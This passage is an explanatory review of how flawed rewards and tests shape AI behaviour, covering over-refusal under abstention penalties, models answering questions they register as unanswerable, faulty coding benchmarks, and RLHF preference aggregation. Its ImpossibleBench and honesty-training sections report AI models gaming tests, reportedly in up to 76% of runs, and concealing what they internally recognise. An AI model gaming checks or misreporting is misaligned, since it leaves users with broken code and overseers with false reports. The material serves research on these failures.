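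Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the rule on a 1.5B model that was right on 70.1% of the grade-school problems it answered. The threshold is therefore 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3. Their results, converted here into penalties, show that the model kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 2.9. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems, although every problem had an answer.

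With a penalty of 9, it is still worth answering any problem that the model solves more than 90% of the time, and a model that gets 70% right overall very likely has many such problems. An ideal optimiser would have answered those and refused the rest, but training taught the model to refuse almost everything. A designer who sets the penalty too high may therefore get a model that refuses even the problems it can reliably solve.

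### Models that notice the fault and answer anyway

The most extensive test of refusals is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Others have a false premise or depend on personal opinion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. The researchers also varied the length of one reasoning model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Longer reasoning made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and on UMWP it became worse at abstaining.

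Comparing the Tülu 3 models isolates the effect of the reward better, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used verifiable rewards. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply during the earlier supervised stage, so the reward is not the only cause. All these models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

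The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but do not report it. The pattern was different in six case studies in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), where the question itself was missing. DeepSeek R1 invented a question in its first paragraph of reasoning and then answered it.

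Bottman and Oblomkov show how a reward can lead a model to report something different from what it registers. They gave a 3B model logic puzzles in which it had to determine whether a conclusion follows from certain facts and rules. If it does not, the correct response is to say so and list everything that does follow. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. They rewarded a correct list separately and gave nothing for a faulty one.

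The model's lists were correct 77% of the time at the start, so the honest response earned more on average than the bluff only if the reward for a correct list exceeded 0.6 / 0.77, or about 0.78. With a reward of 0.62, the model went from recognising 99% of the unprovable conclusions to recognising none. With 0.83, it still recognised 94% and 96% in two runs. With 0.74, slightly below the threshold, the recognition rate fell in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because training had made the lists more reliable.

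The ten models that had stopped reporting unprovable conclusions still represented them differently from provable ones. Before the training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. Given one provable and one unprovable conclusion, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time in these ten models. In this task at least, the reward changed what the models reported without erasing the distinction. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of large models trained on ordinary answer keys.

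### Questions with false premises

A question can also lack an answer because it assumes something untrue. Examples are asking why a harmless food causes a disease, or whether the present king of France is wise when France has no king. The helpful response is to challenge the assumption.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built queries from about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report with evidence that the claim is true. They compared six models with reasoning on and with reasoning either off or reduced to a minimum.

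Reasoning made every model better at rejecting false claims, and overall accuracy rose by 2–11%. But the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the query was a demand. The improvement does not contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, because they compared models with different training, while switching reasoning on in a finished model tests only the effect of the extra reasoning.

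The study also included claims that are partly true and partly false, where neither "yes" nor "no" is right. On these claims, reasoning made four of the six models less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0%, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B from 25.7% to 7.9%, because the models took a definite side more often.

Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training for a single correct final answer makes this worse by encouraging a confident conclusion. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't separate them because it did not vary the training.

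Inventing an answer may also be related to cheating on tasks. In a comparison of 20 models, those that made up commands for a fictional command-line tool also tended to cheat on a coding task that they could not pass honestly. The rank correlation was statistically significant, but it came from the models at the extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. The correlation may reflect a general tendency to bluff, or it may arise because some developers work harder than others on both problems.

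## Coding tests that accept one solution or none

Coding tasks use tests instead of an answer key because many different programs may do the same job. Each test runs a program on a known input and checks the result, and a solution counts as correct if it passes every test. Any program with the right behaviour should pass, but the tests often accept far fewer programs than the task description allows, and sometimes they accept none.

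### Tests written for one change

The best-known coding benchmarks take their tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Someone opens an "issue" describing a bug or a missing feature. A programmer then proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", usually with tests to show that the change works.

SWE-bench (2023) pairs issues from 12 Python projects with the pull requests that resolved them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that the original fix made pass, and older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

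The programmer who wrote the new tests wanted to check one particular change, usually their own, so the tests could rely on any function name that the change introduced. The benchmark uses the same tests to decide whether other solutions, which the programmer never saw, are successful.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of progress.

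### What the engineers found in SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, so it selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

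The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check functions that the description doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but it is at least 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. If no model could solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

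One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of Pylint draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the test file imports the function. If a model's solution has no function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run, even if the solution draws the diagrams correctly.

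Many different changes would satisfy the user, but the tests accept only those that include a specific function name. The issue doesn't require that name, though a model might guess it.

A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has wide tests. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task description mentions only one bug, which is that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, for example, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so 0 should be among the answers. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the first bug correctly but failed the tests for the others.

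### Why it helps to have seen the original fix

The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the original fix. Suppose two models each write a working fix 80% of the time, but a task like the Pylint one also requires the right function name. If the first model produces the right name 5% of the time, it passes 4% of such tasks. If the second has memorized the name and produces it 90% of the time, it passes 72%. These figures are invented, but they show how models that are equally good at fixing bugs can get very different scores.

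OpenAI first noticed the problem in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

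OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

OpenAI concluded that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, though it did not estimate how much this raised any model's score. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

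### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

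The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, so a vague description wasn't always unfair. If every similar function in a project follows the same naming pattern, a competent programmer will notice and follow it. A task is underspecified only if neither the description nor the code gives enough information.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories, two of which are earlier ones renamed. Narrow tests became "overly strict tests", and wide tests became "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the description instead of the tests, but a maintainer could fix either one. In the SymPy task, the maintainer could delete the tests for the two unmentioned bugs or add those bugs to the description.

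The other two categories are new. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Models can pass broken tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review found broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found broken. Low-coverage tests account for some of these passes. The agent review gave low coverage as the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second.

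The models may have inferred the hidden requirements from the code, or they may have known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The 30% figure can't be compared directly with the 59.4% from the earlier audit, which covered only problems that were hard for o3. The 30% may also be too low, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't select.

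Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, disclose the hidden requirements that its tests assume, and give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Disclosing the requirements would let readers see that a failure on the Pylint test may have nothing to do with type hints, though the test would still be unfair.

### Undocumented commands in ProgramBench

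Another solution is to test only what a program does and ignore how its code is organised. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The model, which has no internet access, must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can use any function names, or even a different programming language, so the Pylint problem can't arise.

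The code can be written in many ways, but it must behave like the original program. Yang and colleagues treat that program as the complete specification, so the tests may check any output that stays the same from run to run. They argue that this is fair because the model can discover what the tests expect by running the same commands. They also doubt that anyone can consistently separate meaningful behaviour from accidental detail. For example, the eighth decimal place is irrelevant in many programs but could be vital in one that calculates a satellite's path.

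An AI agent with access to the source code wrote the tests, so it could have tested commands that the documentation leaves out. Yang and colleagues accept that such a command would be nearly impossible to find, and that testing it would be unfair to models. They reviewed all 200 tasks and reported that no test used an undocumented command or option.

A blog post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, states that the tests for seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences, use two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the model doesn't mention. This contradicts the researchers' review, and anyone with the task files could check which is right. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a competing set of 50 tasks and also reports faults in the released ProgramBench, though Vetto has an interest in finding them.

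Even if the post is right, the seqtk task might be possible in a narrow sense. There are 456,976 possible four-letter names and 11,881,376 five-letter ones. A script that tried 1,000 names per second would get through them all in under three and a half hours, and the model has six hours. This would reveal both commands, as long as a wrong name produces a recognisable error. But Yang and colleagues do not want to encourage this kind of blind search. The blog post proposes the more sensible standard of testing mostly what an agent can "reasonably find", though it acknowledges that people will disagree about where to draw the line.

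The scoring increases the effect of any hidden requirement, because a model resolves a task only by passing all of its tests, and a typical task has about 770. If a model had a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently, it would resolve about 46% of such tasks. If one test in each task were impossible for it to pass, it would resolve none. Yang and colleagues also report how often models pass at least 95% of the tests, a measure that a few undiscoverable requirements would affect much less.

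None of the nine models in the original study resolved a single task, which made the claim that the tasks were impossible more plausible. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 later passed every test for a program called cmatrix. So not every task in the benchmark is impossible, but this doesn't settle the dispute about seqtk.

### What these faults might do in training

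The audits show that a model may score low despite doing good work, and that a high score may partly reflect memorization. They don't show how training on faulty tests affects a model.

Developers use tests of this kind as rewards. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training environments built from real software projects, where a passing test suite counts as solving the task. Yang and colleagues note that their method could also produce training data, and Vetto recommends such tests as a source of detailed rewards. Gui attributes some cheating by released models to flaws in their training environments, but the evidence comes from testing finished models rather than training new ones.

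Suppose a model writes ten correct fixes for the Pylint issue, but none uses the name `get_annotation`, which the strict tests require. All ten earn 0, so training doesn't favor any of them. If one fix does use the name, it earns 1 and the other nine earn 0. Training then makes that name more likely, although all ten fixes were equally good. Over thousands of tasks, a model might learn the naming habits of particular programmers, or start adding unrequested features that hidden tests might check for.

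The audits provide no evidence for or against this prediction. To test it directly, researchers could train identical models on the faulty and corrected versions of the same tasks, then compare their work on new tasks.

### Tests that no honest solution should pass

Some of the faulty tasks were contradictory by accident. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created contradictions on purpose to see whether models would follow the description or the tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways:

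- **One-off:** change the expected result of a single test. In one task, a function must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18. The altered test expects three.
- **Conflicting:** keep the original test and add a copy with a different expected result, so that the same function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

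A one-off change puts the tests at odds with the description, while a conflicting change also puts them at odds with each other.

Zhong and colleagues altered 103 difficult programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, making both versions of each. Unlike in the original SWE-bench, the models could see and edit the tests. The researchers instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted any pass as cheating.

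| Tasks | Alteration | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | o3 | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | GPT-5 | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | o3 | 33% |

Tool access, as well as the kind of task, could help explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The models had a full set of tools on SWE-bench and none on the puzzles, and most models cheated more when they had tools. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

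All these models date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, though on ordinary software tasks rather than impossible ones. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to current models.

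### Whether every pass is a cheat

Counting every pass as cheating assumes that no honest solution exists, which can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. When a property, `prop`, tries to use an attribute that doesn't exist, `random_attr`, the error message should name the missing attribute and not the property. The researchers added a test that expects the error to match `prop` as well. But the testing tool only checks whether the message contains the given text, so a message that named the missing attribute and the property that tried to use it would pass both tests. It would arguably be a good error message.

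Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tasks and removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the tests passed with either the original fix or no fix at all. This check catches many mistakes, but one correct fix failing doesn't prove that every correct fix would fail.

Other altered tasks were impossible because the alteration had broken the test file. Some files would not compile, for example. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses ImpossibleBench to study how training affects models, excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Such tasks show how a model reacts to a damaged file rather than to a contradiction.

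These faults make the exact rates less reliable, but they can't explain why the same model behaved so differently on the same tasks when the researchers changed the instructions.

### How the instructions changed the results

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles. All four prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The second left out the instruction to pass the tests. The third asked the model to point out any faulty tests, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the model to stop if it found a faulty test and not to tailor the code to it.

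GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with each of the first two prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Performance on the original puzzles showed no statistically significant difference between prompts.

The loosest prompt contradicts itself, because it asks for a program that both follows the description and passes all the tests, and no program can do both. It seems harsh to call a pass cheating when the user explicitly asked for one. The second prompt doesn't require a pass, but the rates remained high, so the models apparently treated the tests as binding without being told to. The strictest prompt resolves the contradiction by stating which requirement takes priority and what to do when the two conflict.

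The prompt's wording had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. A looser prompt raised these rates to 66% and 55%.

In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, separated two questions that people tend to combine under the word "cheating". The first is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, which makes the evaluation invalid regardless of what the model understood. The second is whether the model is willing to go against the spirit of its instructions. A pass on an impossible task therefore invalidates the measurement under any of the four prompts, but it is much stronger evidence of a fault in the model under the strictest prompt than under the loosest.

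### Letting the model stop and flag the task

Even the strictest prompt included an instruction to stop that the setup didn't enforce. The run continued, with a report of the failed tests after each submission and up to ten submissions in all. On average across the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

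The researchers then let models that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

This is abstention, an option the mouse in the empty maze lacked. GPT-5 and o3 could evidently already recognise many of the contradictions, since neither had been retrained. Qwen3-8B likewise refused many unanswerable mathematics problems when its instructions gave it that option. The experiment doesn't explain why the option to abstain made so little difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

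Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance and reduced cheating, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, but did not eliminate it.

A model can flag a contradiction only if it can see both sides. In the Pylint task, the model can't see that the tests import `get_annotation`, so it could solve the user's problem, find no contradiction to report, and still fail the tests.

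## Whether the people behind a reward have one goal

The Pylint test was unfair, but a maintainer could repair it by finding out what the user wanted. If we treat every flawed reward function this way, as a bad copy of a correct one that the designer had in mind, we assume that the designer had exactly one goal. This assumption is hardest to defend when thousands of people supply the reward by rating responses, but some researchers doubt it even for a single designer.

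### A designer with false beliefs

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat a reward function as a means to an end. The designer expects the agent to visit some states and avoid others, imagines how it would respond to various reward functions, and writes one that seems likely to produce that behaviour.

Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as = or >, and a number between 0 and 1. The comparison is between the occupancy frequency of those states and the number. Occupancy frequency is roughly the share of time the agent spends in the states, with later visits counting for less. "Stay out of the corner" becomes ({corner}, =, 0), and "reach the cheese" becomes ({cheese}, >, 0). If any piece of cheese will do, the set lists every square with cheese. The expectation set is the designer's full list of expectations.

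The designer may be wrong about the environment, so the framework distinguishes the believed environment from the real one. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every policy the designer thinks the agent might choose meets all the expectations in the believed environment. It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy fails at least one expectation in the real environment.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use "misspecified" more broadly than usual, because a reward can describe the designer's goal perfectly and still be misspecified because of some fact about the maze. If the designer wrongly believes that the maze contains cheese, no policy can meet the designer's expectations, so every reward the designer would accept is misspecified. They want the agent to meet those expectations when it can and to recognise when it can't, so the agent must work out what the expectations are, partly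 by questioning the designer.

In the main example, one of two switches takes the agent to a safe end state and the other takes it to an unsafe one. The designer wrongly believes that the left switch is the safe one. If the designer rewards pressing the left switch, the agent ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right switch would lead to the safe state, but the designer would reject that reward as dangerous.

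Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that in some cases no reward function is both acceptable to the designer and free of misspecification in the real environment (Theorem 1). They conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward for both environments, and that methods for finding one, such as inverse reward design, can't work in these cases.

A defender of the true reward can reply that the designer should have rewarded the outcome. Suppose the safe state earns 1 and the unsafe state earns 0. In the environment the designer believes is real, the left-hand switch leads to safety, so the best policy is to press it, and the designer accepts this reward. In the real environment, an agent that knows how the switches work will press the right-hand switch. The same reward works in both environments, and the only error is in the designer's beliefs.

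The proof avoids this reply only because of how it sets up the problem. Its rewards depend on both a state and an action, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn reward only from the two presses. The paper's experiments use rewards that depend on the state alone, and the two-switch example does not work for those.

However, rewarding states isn't always enough. Suppose a designer wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the hall, and it can enter either room first. The designer believes a one-way door leads from the kitchen to the hall, and so expects the robot to spend one step in the kitchen and then stay in the hall for good. In fact, the door leads from the hall to the kitchen. Let k and h be the rewards for each step in the kitchen and the hall, with a discount factor of 0.9.

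- In the believed house, visiting both rooms is worth k + 9h and going straight to the hall is worth 10h, so k must be larger than h.
- In the real house, visiting both rooms is worth h + 9k and going straight to the kitchen is worth 10k, so h must be larger than k.

No choice of k and h works in both houses. But if the state also records which rooms the robot has visited, a reward of 1 for having visited both rooms works in either house. So the defender's reply succeeds here if an "outcome" can include what happened earlier in the run. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow states to carry such records.

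The theorem therefore doesn't show that the designer lacks a single goal. It is more convincing as a warning about the rewards people actually write. Designers often reward the steps they think lead to the goal, and they may ignore states they consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Their false beliefs then become part of the reward, and an agent that optimises it perfectly will act on those beliefs even if its own are more accurate.

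### A designer who has not settled the question

A designer with accurate beliefs may still have no view on an unusual case. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards a piece of cheese. It may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Would it chase a new piece that replaced the old one? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later?

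It is generally hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal described by a list of conditions or the same goal with one more condition added. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They write about agents' goals, but the same questions apply to the designer who put the cheese in the maze.

Many of these questions have answers that nobody has looked for yet, though there will always be another detail to test. For example, an experimenter can find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece by swapping the cheese and watching.

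The paper's own experiment has a similar weakness. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks do not encode goals directly, though they accept that the classifier may have been unsuitable. But each network had still learned a particular task, which anyone could probably have identified by running the network on examples of both.

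Missing information alone doesn't make a goal indeterminate, so the argument also needs a premise about when we are justified in attributing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On this view, several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. "This cheese" and "any cheese" describe the mouse's goal equally well as long as the cheese stays where it is. After a swap, they predict different behaviour, and what the mouse does can count against one of them.

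A designer may have decided the matter without saying so, or may never have considered it but would give the same answer however the question was worded. In both cases, asking the designer would supply the missing information. The case for indeterminacy is stronger if the answer depends on the wording. Suppose the designer says yes when asked whether the mouse may take a fresher piece, but no when asked whether it may ignore the piece the designer chose. Both questions describe the same run, so the designer probably had no settled preference. A reward function must still score that run, so whoever writes it decides for the designer.

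The yellow-line test may be a case of this kind, since the researchers had no obvious reason to prefer the gem or the red line. But the argument about granularity does not show how common such cases are. To find out, someone would have to ask designers about situations they hadn't foreseen, repeating the questions in different words.

### Fitting one reward to many people

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of writing the reward by hand. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, which scores each response. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

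The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(a rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. The developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best fit puts A's score above B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

This formula treats the 40% who chose B as noise around a single shared reward. As *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes, most RLHF methods still make this assumption. But the same split could come from two groups who disagree and are both certain:

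| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | |

Most raters slightly prefer A to B, but the rest find A worthless. The fitted model ranks A first, although B has a much higher average value.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. This includes the group the rater belongs to, the instructions they were following and passing lapses of judgement. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly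 but greatly harms students who need the grant.

A better fitting method would not solve this. Suppose the first group valued B at 0 instead of 0.9, and the second valued A at 0.9 instead of 0. Every vote would be the same, but A's average would be 0.96 and B's 0.4. No method that uses only the votes can rank the responses correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

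The example assumes that raters always choose the response they value more. If they choose less reliably when the difference is small, the votes partly reflect how much they care. The second group would still choose B almost every time, but the first group, whose gap is only 0.1, would often choose B too. A would win only if the first group chose it more than five sixths of the time, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

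Standards other than average value are also reasonable. Averaging assumes that values are comparable between people, and a believer in majority rule might be content with A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The problem is that fitting the model determines which standard is used without anyone having considered the choice.

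### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

With only two responses, the fitted model favors the one most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, it ranks them by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a response with a higher fitted score also has a higher Borda count, which is its average actual win rate. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its Borda count, an equation they trace to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes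 unlimited data and lets each response have any score.

The Borda count depends on which other responses are available. Suppose the developers add C, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. The first group now ranks the responses A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
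| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The change happens to favour the response with the higher average, but a slightly worse paraphrase of A would have helped A instead. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots often produce many versions of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how many versions of each the developers happened to sample. One remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone must first define "close".

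Raters can also exploit the rule. If the first group pretends to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins again with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. This describes careless raters fairly well, but it does not fit the example, where people disagree strongly about A and hardly at all about B.

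Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a fitted reward can rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. The proof covers simple linear models, and later work extends it to richer ones. Such a ranking is unlikely in practice, but Borda count would never produce one.

### Learning a distribution of values

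Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of values for each response instead of a single score. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that raters prefer a to b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, "categorical" version spreads probability over a fixed list of values. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response.

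The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model's input did not include which instruction a rater had followed. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated r², the share of total variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the datasets lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But the mean-and-variance version had the same r² on the combined data as the categorical version had on the harmlessness data alone, so r² is only useful for comparing models of the same type.

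The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful. For the "cautious" rows, the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its range instead of its mean.

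| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

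Learning a range of values was not enough by itself. Both new versions had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary model until the researchers used the cautious score. That score works here because raters disagree about a response that is helpful but harmful, so its range of values is wide and its 1st percentile is low. The researchers tested only the reward models' judgements and did not train a chatbot with them.

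Caution would be the wrong response to some other disagreements. In the Pell Grant example, raters disagree about information that poorer students need, and a cautious score would mark that information down even further.

The learned ranges may also be wrong, because the method treats the values of two responses as independent. In the earlier example, 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 1. If these values were independent, A would beat B 36% of the time and tie with it 24% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the categorical version would predict that 48% of raters prefer A, when 60% do. Training would therefore push the model away from the correct ranges. The method can still show that people disagree, but the values it learns for them need separate evidence.

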